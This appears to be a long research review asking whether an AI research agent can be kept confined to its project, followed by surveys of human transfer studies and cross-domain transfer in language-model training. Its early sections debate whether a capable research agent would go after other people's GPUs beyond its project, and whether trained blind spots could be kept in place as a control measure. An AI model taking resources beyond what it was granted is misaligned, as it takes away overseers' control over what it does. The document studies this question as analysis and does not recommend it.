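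Gillen's method of thinking about related things also seems to work. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tenth king of Nepal. It gave a wrong name with reasoning turned off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The researchers then took the facts from the model's reasoning on many such questions, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning turned off. This preserved most of the benefit of reasoning. Some of the benefit came from extra computation alone, since filling the reasoning space with "Let me think" over and over raised accuracy on one test from 20.6% to 26.2%. Recalling related facts can also mislead the model when some of them are false. On the same test, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the recalled facts were true, compared with 26.4% when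 at least one was false.

The closest evidence on MacDermott's question about training comes from *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* by Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025). They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on obscure facts, then tested it on common facts of other kinds that it had previously failed to recall. It now recalled 10.1% of them, compared with 1% for a copy trained to imitate correct answers to the same training questions. The model had learned something general about searching its memory, but it still couldn't recall most of the facts. The training used short factual questions rather than long tasks, so we can infer little from it about the effect of six months of research practice.

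*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows more precisely, in much smaller models, what such a skill can depend on. Jang, Kim and Lee taught two copies of a model the capitals of invented countries with sentences such as "The capital of X is Y". One copy had seen only sentences of this kind before, and it could not name any of the new capitals when the request was a list item, "- Capital of X:". The other had practised five forms of request on different countries, and it named 97.7% of them. Earlier practice with currencies instead of capitals gave 90%. The practice had taught a way of retrieving facts that carried over to new facts and even to a new kind of fact, as Gillen would predict. But this skill also depended on wording, which is the sort of arbitrary dependence that MacDermott describes. The better copy named only 17% and 23% of the capitals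 on two forms of request that shared no pair of consecutive tokens with any practised form.

The reversal curse is probably a minor obstacle for the research system. "Where could I get more GPUs?" is an ordinary question, and a model that reasons at length could easily answer it. MacDermott needs to explain why that question wouldn't come up in the system's reasoning.

### "Blah", the letter g and a style of research

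He offers three thought experiments, meant to show that training can affect which strategies a model considers without changing its goal.

In the simplest case, developers train a capable agent to answer only "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah". MacDermott is more than 80% confident that the model would usually learn a plain if-then rule and do no planning about how to say "blah". Gillen wasn't sure, because the same network produces every token and so might run the same planner everywhere. The planner might choose "blah" because saying it has become one of its goals, or because it predicts punishment otherwise. It might even use such easy moments to plan ahead in the background. Gillen argued that the result depends on which solution is simplest for a network that already contains a planner. But "blah" is a single token, and a small change near the network's output might be enough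 to handle it separately, so he conceded this case but not cases involving longer behaviours.

In the next example, developers train a model on very hard tasks but never let it use the letter g in its written reasoning. MacDermott expects the model to find synonyms and perhaps even a private language, but he still thinks it would be less likely to use a technique called "graph aggregation". Gillen agrees that the model's choices would probably shift somewhat when a problem has many solutions. When a problem has only one, he expects the model to find it however many g's it contains, because failing at such problems would have reduced its reward during training. The same reasoning suggests that the research system might overlook other people's GPUs when a smaller experiment would do, but not when the project is impossible without them.

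In the last thought experiment, GPT-4 monitors the model's reasoning and rewards ideas that resemble those of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. MacDermott expects the model to consider a different range of strategies and to miss some good ones. Gillen objects that this is a very specific prediction about a future AI's internals. The training might instead change its preferences or its memory, or add hundreds of small biases, and each would carry over to new situations differently. If the style became part of the model's goal, it could persist even when it made the research worse. A blind spot would be less stable, because after six months of reading other people's work, the agent might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas, ask others how they come up with theirs, and practise.

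AI research agents in 2026 were not good at correcting themselves in this way. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 attempts at 100 research tasks and concluded that agents lack a "metacognitive loop", the ability to check their results against the evidence, act on problems and question their approach. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules, including the right one, and then guessed without consulting the list. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents managed GPUs and ran large experiments without help, but had trouble finding new approaches when the evidence went against their hypotheses.

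These failures don't refute Gillen, whose claim is about a system that can complete a truly novel project. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* could not produce work at the level of a top conference, partly because they failed to change course. That fits his view that research at this level requires self-correction. But self-correction may not eliminate every blind spot. An agent has a good chance of noticing one that keeps ruining its experiments, but it might never notice one that rarely affects its work.

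Developers could also try to maintain a blind spot. In the comments on the dialogue by Gillen and mattmacdermott, one reader suggested blocking an agent's reflection on its higher-level aims and habits while leaving the ordinary trial and error that research needs. Another replied that this was possible but would take a deep understanding of the system's internals. The block would have to keep working while the agent spent six months on a seemingly impossible problem, even while the block was hindering the solution.

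### What separates the two views

Gillen first asked whether the research system would be *capable* of carrying out the GPU steps. MacDermott preferred to talk about its propensity, or inclination, to do so, and Gillen said that was what he had meant. But several of their arguments are mainly about ability. The ten unfamiliar parts of a project are evidence that the system could handle the GPU steps, and the reversal curse is evidence that it might not be able to find a fact it needs. The examples of the letter g and the research style are about propensity, because they concern which options the system tends to consider. Noticing and filling gaps involves both ability and propensity, since a system may be able to search its memory for a missing resource but not always do so.

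To get from ability to inclination, Gillen must also assume that a system trained on enormous numbers of hard problems will try to solve almost any new problem that gets in its way. He believes this, and it is plausible for a system that succeeds at novel research. But it is the point in dispute, and neither of them had an experiment that tested it.

By the end they agreed that research at this level takes some goal-directed planning, that some knowledge is harder to retrieve than other knowledge, and that training can give a system habits that affect its behaviour without being goals. They still disagreed about what happens when such habits get in the way of solving a hard problem. MacDermott expects many of them to persist, while Gillen expects planning to override them often. In a comment, someone who appears to be Gillen tries to put MacDermott's view in its best form, suggesting that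 a model might learn a broad pattern such as "things a person wouldn't do" and leave the GPUs alone for that reason, even if taking them would be easy and useful. Such a model would be able to act outside its project, and might even think of doing so, but wouldn't be inclined to.

MacDermott proposed an experiment for a version of the "blah" case. Researchers would train a model to perform a complicated algorithm, then add the "blah" rule and look inside the network to see whether the model had modified the algorithm or bypassed it. This would show how a simple exception works, but not whether an agent overlooks useful options.

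A more direct test would start with two copies of a model that can already explain how people get computing power. Researchers would train both on many long projects, but leave out of one copy's training every case where someone gets resources from outside the project. They would then give both copies a project too large for their GPUs, with extra machines free to anyone who asked, so that neither copy had a reason to avoid them. If the copy with the gap in its training plans well for getting the machines when asked to, but never looks for them unprompted, MacDermott is right about that model. Gillen is right about it if that copy looks for them as readily as the other one does.

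The researchers could also vary whether a smaller experiment would be enough, because Gillen's reasoning about the letter g implies that the copies should differ less when no easier option exists. They could also let the projects run for months. If the copy with the gap starts looking for outside resources only after many failures, without a hint from anyone, it will have corrected its own blind spot.

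## Does reasoning skill carry across domains in people?

In more than a century of transfer experiments, psychologists have found that practice in one subject rarely helps people much in a distant one, yet people can learn an enormous variety of things.

Schools around 1900 claimed that their exercises improved pupils' general powers of attention and accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth's *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901) tested this idea on much narrower skills. Six people guessed the areas of paper shapes, practised on rectangles, checking the true area after each guess, and then guessed the original shapes again. Five of the six did better on rectangles than on triangles, circles and other shapes of similar size. Two people got worse at the other shapes. The sixth person had apparently learned to correct for a tendency to guess too low, which helps with any shape.

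In another experiment, Thorndike and Woodworth had five people practise marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*. Their accuracy with other pairs of letters improved most for *s* with *p* and *e* with *r*, each of which includes a practised letter. From results like these they concluded that practising one task probably improves another only where the two share *identical elements*, such as a letter to look for or a habit of correcting one's guesses. They called their experiments rough, and so few people provide very little evidence for a theory of the mind, but later work has mostly supported their conclusion.

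### Having the solution and not noticing it

Sometimes the shared element is an idea, and people who know the idea still don't use it. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The doctor can solve the problem by aiming several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 8% of students thought of this unaided.

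Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will blow up a large force but not a small one, so he splits his army into small groups that converge on the fortress along different roads. Of the students who read this story and were told to try using it, 76% solved the doctor's problem.

In a later experiment, students memorised the story and two irrelevant ones for what they thought was a memory test, then tried to solve the doctor's problem. Eleven of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might contain a hint solved it. Only three of the 15 who were not told this solved it, and probably only one of those three had used the story. Both groups remembered the story about equally well. The groups were small, but Pedone et al. (2001) describe the same pattern across Gick and Holyoak's experiments. About 10% of people solved the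 problem without the story, about 30% solved it after reading the story, and roughly another 50% solved it after a hint.

Most of these students could use the idea but didn't think of it. The story about the general and his army also narrowed the range of ideas they had. Among students who hadn't read it, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2% of those who had.

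Gillen would expect a good researcher to have learned to search memory for whatever a plan is missing. These students had many years of education, and most of them either didn't search or searched badly. People have less reason to keep searching during a short puzzle than during a six-month project, though. Gick and Holyoak also note that students with a hint could check three stories one by one, whereas in everyday life almost anything in memory might be useful.

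### Chess masters and brain training

Much of a chess master's advantage comes from knowing chess positions rather than from general reasoning skill. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed boards to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. When the board showed about 25 pieces from the middle of a real game, the master placed around 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage. In later experiments, stronger players usually had some advantage on random boards too, but it was much smaller than on real positions.

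Chase and Simon's explanation is that masters remember familiar groups of pieces as single units, or *chunks*. They also cite Adriaan de Groot's earlier finding that masters consider better moves than weaker players do, but not more of them. This fits Rohin Shah's point that most of the skill in a search may lie in coming up with a few good candidates. A master's chunks are specific to chess, so they don't help in other fields such as tax law.

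Many schools and companies have hoped that chess, music or memory exercises would improve thinking in general. Chess players score higher than non-players on cognitive tests, as Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues found in *Checking the "Academic Selection" argument*, but people who are already good at such tests may be more likely to take up chess and keep playing. *Beyond the 64 Squares*, a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) of 24 studies with 5,221 participants, found that chess lessons had an average benefit of about a third of a standard deviation. However, only one of those studies compared chess with a placebo activity, and it found no difference. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that better-designed studies of chess, music and memory training tended to find smaller benefits.

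*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined meta-analyses covering almost 22,000 participants. Training working memory, which holds information in mind for a short time, improved performance on other memory tasks by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. Correcting for placebo effects and for studies that went unpublished because they found nothing reduced this gain to 0.19, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The corrected effect on distant abilities such as reasoning and language was zero, both for working memory training and for training in chess, music and video games.

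The more a memory task resembled the training, the larger the gains, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted. Sala and Gobet also report this pattern in *Working memory training in typically developing children*. The result for music is still disputed. *Near and far transfer* reanalyses an earlier dataset of Sala and Gobet's and finds a significant effect, partly because the original analysis had left out near-transfer results for some groups but not others. It still accepts that far transfer is rare.

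### How can a general ability exist without transfer?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in the early 20th century and proposed that a single factor of general intelligence, called *g*, lies behind the correlations. Such a factor can exist even though training one skill rarely improves a distant one, because the correlations describe differences between people, not how one person changes with training.

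A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose a person's score on any test is

score = a × g + s

where g is the same for every test the person takes, s is skill specific to that test, and a is how strongly the test depends on g. If all three quantities use standard units and a is 0.7 for two tests, their scores will have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Someone who practises the first test for a month raises s for that test only. The score on the second test doesn't move, but people with a high g still tend to do well on both.

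g may be partly a matter of how fast people learn. Sala and colleagues explain in this way why some people excel in several fields, since they acquire each new body of knowledge faster than others do and don't need skill from one field to carry over to the next. There may also be no single mechanism behind g. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, compares it to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, because both depend on things like lung capacity, but no organ of fitness exists. Similarly, g is no proof that people have one planning procedure that they use for everything.

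Schooling is much broader training than chess lessons, and it does raise scores on general tests. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds one to five IQ points. Some of the studies used changes in the law that had kept pupils in school longer, so brighter pupils choosing to stay doesn't fully explain the result.

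In the model, schooling could raise g, or it could raise s on many tests by teaching vocabulary, arithmetic and other skills that the tests draw on. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary compared these explanations in 2015 with data from about 1,100 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and a set of tests at about 70. Gains in specific skills fitted the data better than a gain in g. If that is right, years of varied training can make someone better at a wide range of tasks without improving a general ability.

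### Is human intelligence general at all?

Some researchers think human intelligence isn't general. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued on a podcast in late 2025 that it is highly specialised and only seems general to us, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said people are bad at chess compared with computers because they don't have enough memory to explore many lines of play. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that even the champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. The paper also argues that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

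Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis calls a system generally intelligent if it could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks the human brain comes close to this. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone build a Boeing 747.

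Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but most possible problems have no pattern to find and nobody needs to solve them. A mind could fail at nearly all of them and still plan well in every domain that matters to people. Goldfeder and colleagues credit people with an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize", though only for the kinds of task they evolved to handle. If those include designing aircraft, the range is very wide. Hassabis's theoretical point doesn't settle much either, because a system that could learn tax law given unlimited time may be useless at it today.

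### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally.

If each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, there are eight ways to fill them. Whichever box you open first, it contains a prize in four of the eight cases. If it is empty, the next box contains a prize in two of the remaining four, again whichever you choose. Every method of choosing boxes therefore finds a prize within two boxes in six of the eight cases, because knowing what is in one box doesn't help you predict what is in the others.

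Now suppose that whenever a box has a prize, so does every box to its right, which leaves only four of the eight cases. The right-hand box has a prize in three of them and the left-hand box in only one, so it is better to start on the right. The theorem no longer applies, because the problems now have a structure that a method can use.

Chollet makes this point about the real world, where the laws of physics make some problems far more likely than others. The theorem rules out a method that beats all others on every conceivable problem, but it doesn't rule out one that works well in chess, tax law and machine-learning research. Those fields might share regularities, such as the usefulness of breaking a goal into parts.

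Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a specialist should win because a system that divides a finite amount of energy among ever more tasks has a share for each that approaches zero. But this assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others, much as the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues assumed that situations have nothing in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and can harm when they compete. Researchers have to measure how much structure real domains share.

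Chollet agrees that people are specialised in some ways. They are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. Only the goal has changed, so this human skill is much harder to retarget than the search Wentworth describes. People can still understand the new goal and could write a program to pursue it, which is closer to what Wentworth has in mind.

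### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet's main proposal is to separate skill at a task from efficiency at acquiring new skills. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into new skills, taking into account how different the new tasks are from earlier ones. In people, skill and learning efficiency usually go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have been able to learn it, and could probably have learned many other things instead.

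Developers can make a machine skilled at a task by giving it enough data. Chollet imagines a table that stores a good move for each of a vast number of situations in a video game. When a new situation comes up, the program looks up the most similar one. With enough entries it could play any such game well, although it would have almost no ability to handle anything new. In a real case, OpenAI Five beat top human players at the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. When the public got access to it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

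This distinction also exposes a gap in the transfer experiments. Thorndike and Woodworth noted that they had measured how well people did on a second task, not how fast they could improve at it. Practice might leave someone no better at a new task on the first day but quicker to learn it over the following month. The meta-analysis by Sala and colleagues likewise used only tests taken right after training. Its null result covers tests of reasoning, which people often treat as a measure of learning ability, but doesn't directly show how fast the participants would have learned a new subject.

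### From people to language models

The people in these experiments had spent many years learning to talk, count, plan and deal with others. They brought whatever general skill this had given them to the first test, so a few weeks of memory exercises may have had little to add. The experiments therefore resemble fine-tuning a finished language model more than training it originally. They give good reason to doubt that narrow extra practice will improve everything else. They can't show whether varied experience produces general skill, because testing that would require raising children inside a single domain.

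Language models also train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so few human tasks are completely new to them. If Thorndike and Woodworth are right about identical elements, a model could do well in many domains just because its training covered so many of those elements. Good results in many domains therefore wouldn't prove that models have a common planner. AI benchmark scores correlate with one another, as human test scores do, but a factor like g in those scores wouldn't prove it either.

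How a model got its skill may not matter for confinement, though. Suppose a company wants a tax assistant that can't run a marketing campaign. An assistant that learned marketing from a million examples can still run one, even if it would be slow to learn a subject nobody has written about. Chollet's distinction matters more for domains left out of training, where a system that relies on skill learned from many examples would fail and an efficient learner might soon catch up.

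Some human limits may also be weaker in models. A student can't compare a puzzle with everything in memory, but a model that reasons at length can try many more ideas before it stops, and may find the analogy to the story of the general and his fortress without a hint.

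## Does training a language model in one domain improve it in others?

Training a language model in one domain often improves it in others. Models trained only on mathematics problems have become better at programming, science questions and even conversation, a wider improvement than psychologists usually find when people practise one subject. But the gains are uneven. Models seem to improve little at logic puzzles from training in other domains, and training a model to imitate maths solutions can make it worse at following instructions. Researchers also disagree about whether maths is a good subject to train on.

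In most of the experiments, researchers take a base model, train it further in one domain and compare its scores in other domains before and after. They mostly use Alibaba's publicly available Qwen models, in sizes from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

### Practising maths and copying it

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether the new models setting records on maths tests nearly every week had also become better at anything else. They used four maths tests and four tests of reasoning in science, programming, planning and medicine. Another four tests needed little reasoning, with tasks such as following instructions or answering questions about a short text.

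To measure how far a gain in maths spreads, they defined a *Transferability Index*. It starts from the average relative gain in a group of tests:

gain = average of (new score − old score) / old score

The index compares this gain with the gain in maths:

index = 100 × (gain in the other group) / (gain in maths)

If a model's maths scores double on average and its scores in another group rise by half, its index for that group is 50. If it improves at maths but gets worse in the other group, the index is negative.

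Huan and colleagues evaluated more than 20 models and list the index for 15. All nine of these that were trained with supervised fine-tuning had a negative index for tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning had a positive one. The two groups were closer on the other reasoning tests, where eight of the nine fine-tuned models and all six reinforcement learning models had a positive index. But the models also differed in size and training data, and some were trained on subjects besides maths.

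Huan and colleagues therefore trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 maths problems. One copy imitated correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Another learned by reinforcement, using only the final answers. Their scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
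| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

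Both copies of the model became much better at competition maths and science. The copy trained to imitate solutions got worse at programming and far worse at following instructions, while the copy trained with reinforcement learning improved on every test.

The last four rows give the second copy's index for tasks that need little reasoning. The copy's relative gains on these tasks were 182%, 9.3%, 1.2% and 14.0%, an average of 51.6%. Its gains on the four maths tests averaged 175.9%, so the index is 100 × 51.6 / 175.9, or 29.3. Most of the index comes from CoQA, where the model started at only 10%. Without CoQA, the index would be 4.6.

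The scores themselves are a better guide than the index, which can also be misleading when a model improves little at maths, because the gain in maths is the denominator. Huan and colleagues trained a third copy to imitate solutions written without extended reasoning. It improved only slightly at maths but, like the others, did much better on the planning test, so its index for other reasoning was 741.5.

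Imitation may do so much damage because it pushes the model towards another model's way of writing at every token, whereas reinforcement learning works with the model's own attempts. Huan and colleagues asked both copies for an email telling a boss that the user was quitting, and counted the tokens whose ranking had changed in training. The response from the copy trained by reinforcement had 14, and the other had 158, including many uses of "Wait" and "Hmm" that belonged in a long maths solution. However, some of the damage may come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment and was 50 times as large in the imitation run.

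Another comparison favours reinforcement learning but is hard to interpret. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement on 5,000 maths problems and another by imitation on 5,000 worked solutions from a different collection. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the first copy rose from 58.5% to 82.9% and the second only to 62.2%. But the second copy also got worse at maths, falling from 71.6% to 65.8% on MATH500, a standard test, so its HumanEval score is weak evidence about how maths skill transfers.

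*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a cleaner test of transfer between much more similar domains. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Before this training, the model already answered the problems in the right format and got 83% of them right. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 88%, while imitation alone resulted in 82%.

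### Which domains help which?

Reinforcement learning doesn't help all domains equally. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. In a simulation problem, the model must work out what a program will output, or what input it received, without running it. A table problem is a question about one or more tables of data. The researchers trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems from a single domain and tested each copy on all six.

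Scores in maths, programming and science rose after training in other domains, while scores in logic, simulation and table tasks improved mainly when the model was trained on them directly. The benefit also depended on difficulty. Training in other domains helped with simple programming exercises and standard maths problems, but much less with competition maths and recent contest programming. It made almost no difference on the hardest tests, such as ARC-AGI, where the model has to work out a rule from pairs of grids and apply it to a new grid.

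Cheng and colleagues suspect that this pattern comes from the models' original training, which included a lot of maths, code and science. Reinforcement learning in any domain might then bring out abilities the model already has. Their Pass@N results fit this idea. On AIME problems, the smaller base model caught up with its trained version when both had 64 attempts, so training had mostly made it more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. On zebra puzzles, which involve using clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house, the trained models kept their lead over many attempts.

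The researchers also trained a copy on all six domains together, with 3,000 problems from each. In most domains it did about as well as the copy trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. The domains therefore didn't interfere much with one another, at least with only six of them.

There is weaker evidence that this variety produced a skill that works in a seventh domain, as it should if the argument from varied training is right. Cheng and colleagues trained models on the full collection and gave them two tests outside the six domains. The smaller GURU model scored 35.8% on following instructions and 18.6% on LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks. General Reasoner, a model of the same size trained mainly on science and technical subjects, scored slightly higher on both, at 39.6% and 19.8%. The larger GURU model matched a maths-trained model on following instructions and beat it on LiveBench,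 34.3% to 28.3%. This is some support for a benefit from variety, but only in the larger model and on one of the two tests.

The choice of problems within a domain can also change the result. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model on mostly hard maths problems instead of a mixture, it scored higher on competition maths (21.7% compared with 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval, a programming test (73.1% compared with 82.3%). Its score on a harder table test was 3.5 points higher. Whether maths training helps with programming may therefore depend on the choice of maths problems.

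### Is maths a good subject to practise?

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, ranked maths among the least useful domains for improving other domains. They used the same six domains as GURU, but with only 1,000 problems from each and mainly small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for maths. Tables were among the domains that needed their own data in GURU, so a domain can help others even if it gains little from them.

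They also estimated transfer during training. A *gradient* is a list of how the error in a domain responds to a small change in each of the network's numbers. If domains A and B have gradients g_A and g_B, a training step of size η on A changes the error in B by roughly

−η (g_A · g_B)

When the dot product of two domains' gradients is positive, a small training step that reduces the error in one domain also reduces it in the other. The gradients for tables pointed in similar directions to those for simulation, science and logic. The gradients for maths and programming aligned only weakly with those for the other domains, and often pointed the opposite way.

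Yang and colleagues had a program use this estimate, along with a measure of how fast the model was learning, to choose which domain the model practised next. The program chose maths less often than random selection would. In both models, average accuracy across 14 tests was about two points higher than with random selection, and maths accuracy was no lower. Llama scored 46.9% on a standard maths test, compared with 41.9% under random selection. Practice in other domains apparently helped with maths even though the gradients predicted little benefit, so the estimate seems to miss some of the transfer that matters over a whole training run.

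In Zhu, Alur and Kang's *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), maths was instead the best subject to train on. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on maths, programming, general knowledge or database queries and tested each copy on the other three. Training on maths helped in every domain, with a gain of 25.9 points on general knowledge. Database queries were the most isolated domain. The copy trained on them had a guaranteed accuracy of about 56% on them, while no other copy had one above 13%.

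The word "guaranteed" matters here, because Zhu and colleagues wanted a figure that a model's true accuracy would exceed with 95% confidence. For tests outside the training domain, they calculated it as

guaranteed accuracy = measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

where m is the number of test problems, n is the number of answers per problem and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 4,096 problems, 64 answers to each and a δ of 0.05, the margin is about 2.4 points. This changes how we should read their worst result, a fall of 4.0 points in maths after training on database queries. They seem to compare the guaranteed figure with the base model's measured accuracy, which has no such margin. If so, the measured fall was only about 1.6 points. The gain on general knowledge would be slightly larger than 25.9 points.

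The two rankings of maths do not directly contradict each other, because the studies covered different domains. Zhu and colleagues had no separate domains for logic, simulation or tables, which made up half of those in Yang and colleagues' study, though their general knowledge questions included some on logic. Zhu and colleagues also trained for longer, with 200 steps on maths. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 problems twice, which amounts to only about 30 steps at the batch size they report.

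Maths practice might also have a benefit that shows up only later. In *Reasoning Curriculum*, Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to imitate 10,000 maths solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They then used reinforcement learning on maths alone, and finally on six domains together. The maths stage improved science and table scores but lowered programming and simulation scores, and logic scores stayed close to zero.

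Yet models that went through the maths stage ended up better in every domain than models that skipped it. Across all tests, Qwen averaged 61.3% with the maths stage and 57.7% without it. On BoxNet, one of the logic tests, Llama reached 96.2% with it and 75.2% without. Most transfer experiments in people would have missed a delayed benefit like this. But the maths stage also added training, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra training rather than from maths.

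### From conversation to maths

A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but not whether advice about a difficult colleague is any good. For requests like this, developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Yin and colleagues compared the two kinds of training using the same method and the same number of prompts. One copy of Qwen3-4B-Base practised on 5,000 maths problems with an automatic check. Another practised on 5,000 chat requests with a reward model and never saw a reference answer. Their scores, again in per cent, were:

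| Test | Before training | After maths practice | After chat practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (standard maths) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2024–2026 (competition maths) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Chat practice helped with standard maths and programming almost as much as maths practice did. Maths practice also improved conversation, but much less than chat practice did. A larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, showed the same pattern. A language model judged the conversations. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, the scores were lower, but chat practice still came out well ahead.

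They also varied the prompts and the reward separately. Using the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score from 29.9% to 34.3% on maths problems and from 35.1% to 47.8% on questions from many subjects. The reward model seems to help most when answers to a prompt can differ in more than the final result. Maths and programming scores changed much less across these combinations.

The gains are also surprisingly large for so little training. After only 1,000 chat requests and 15 rounds of training, the model scored 76.4% on MATH500 and 83.5% on HumanEval. It can't have learned to program from so few conversations, even if a few were about code, so the training must mostly have brought out abilities the model already had.

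### How much of the gain is better reasoning?

A base model may be able to solve a problem and still fail a test because it doesn't give the answer in the required form. Further training in almost any domain can fix this, and the result looks like transfer. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, the base model scored 10.7% on multiple-choice planning questions, which is lower than guessing would normally score. After training on maths, all three copies scored above 65%, including the two trained by imitation. Some of this gain may come from better planning, but the low starting score suggests that the base model often failed to give a usable answer.

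The same problem affects the largest gain Zhu and colleagues report. Their maths and general knowledge tests both required the final answer to be inside a marked box. A model that learned to use the box during maths training would score higher on general knowledge without reasoning any better. Training on programming or database queries would not have taught it to use the box, which may be one reason maths looked like the best subject to train on.

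Answer formats can also hide transfer. Maths-trained models scored around 1% or less on the zebra puzzles in the GURU study, even though the test gave partial credit. Filling in the grid at random would normally score higher, so these models probably often failed to produce a readable grid. They may also have been bad at the puzzles, but the score can't separate the two failures. Database queries likewise had to appear between special tags, so that domain may be less isolated than it looks.

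Programming scores need similar caution. Before maths training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 32.9% on HumanEval, while the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base scored 58.5%. The larger model probably wasn't that much worse at programming. After the training, the larger model scored 87.2% and the smaller one 82.9%, so the training seems to have removed some obstacle that had little to do with programming skill.

Learning the answer format does not explain all the gains. Yin and colleagues found that on MATH500 the base model had reasoned correctly but misformatted its answer in only 1.8% of cases. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after chat practice, almost as far as after maths practice. The model that improved on school word problems also already answered in the right format. Pang and colleagues' models had learned to write out long solutions before the maths stage began, so their later rise in science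 and table scores is better evidence of transfer than a comparison with a base model would be. For the same reason, the fall in their programming and simulation scores is harder to dismiss.

A higher score on a reasoning test doesn't necessarily mean that a new skill has carried over from another domain. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which Qwen models improved at maths when the rewards were random or even known to be wrong. If rewards with no useful information can improve maths scores, an improvement after training on programming or conversation is weak evidence of what that training taught. The change to the network can also be tiny. Zhu and colleagues compressed the effect of their maths training into less than one kilobyte, which is too small to hold much medical or legal knowledge. Any better answers on those subjects must have come mostly from knowledge the model already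 had.

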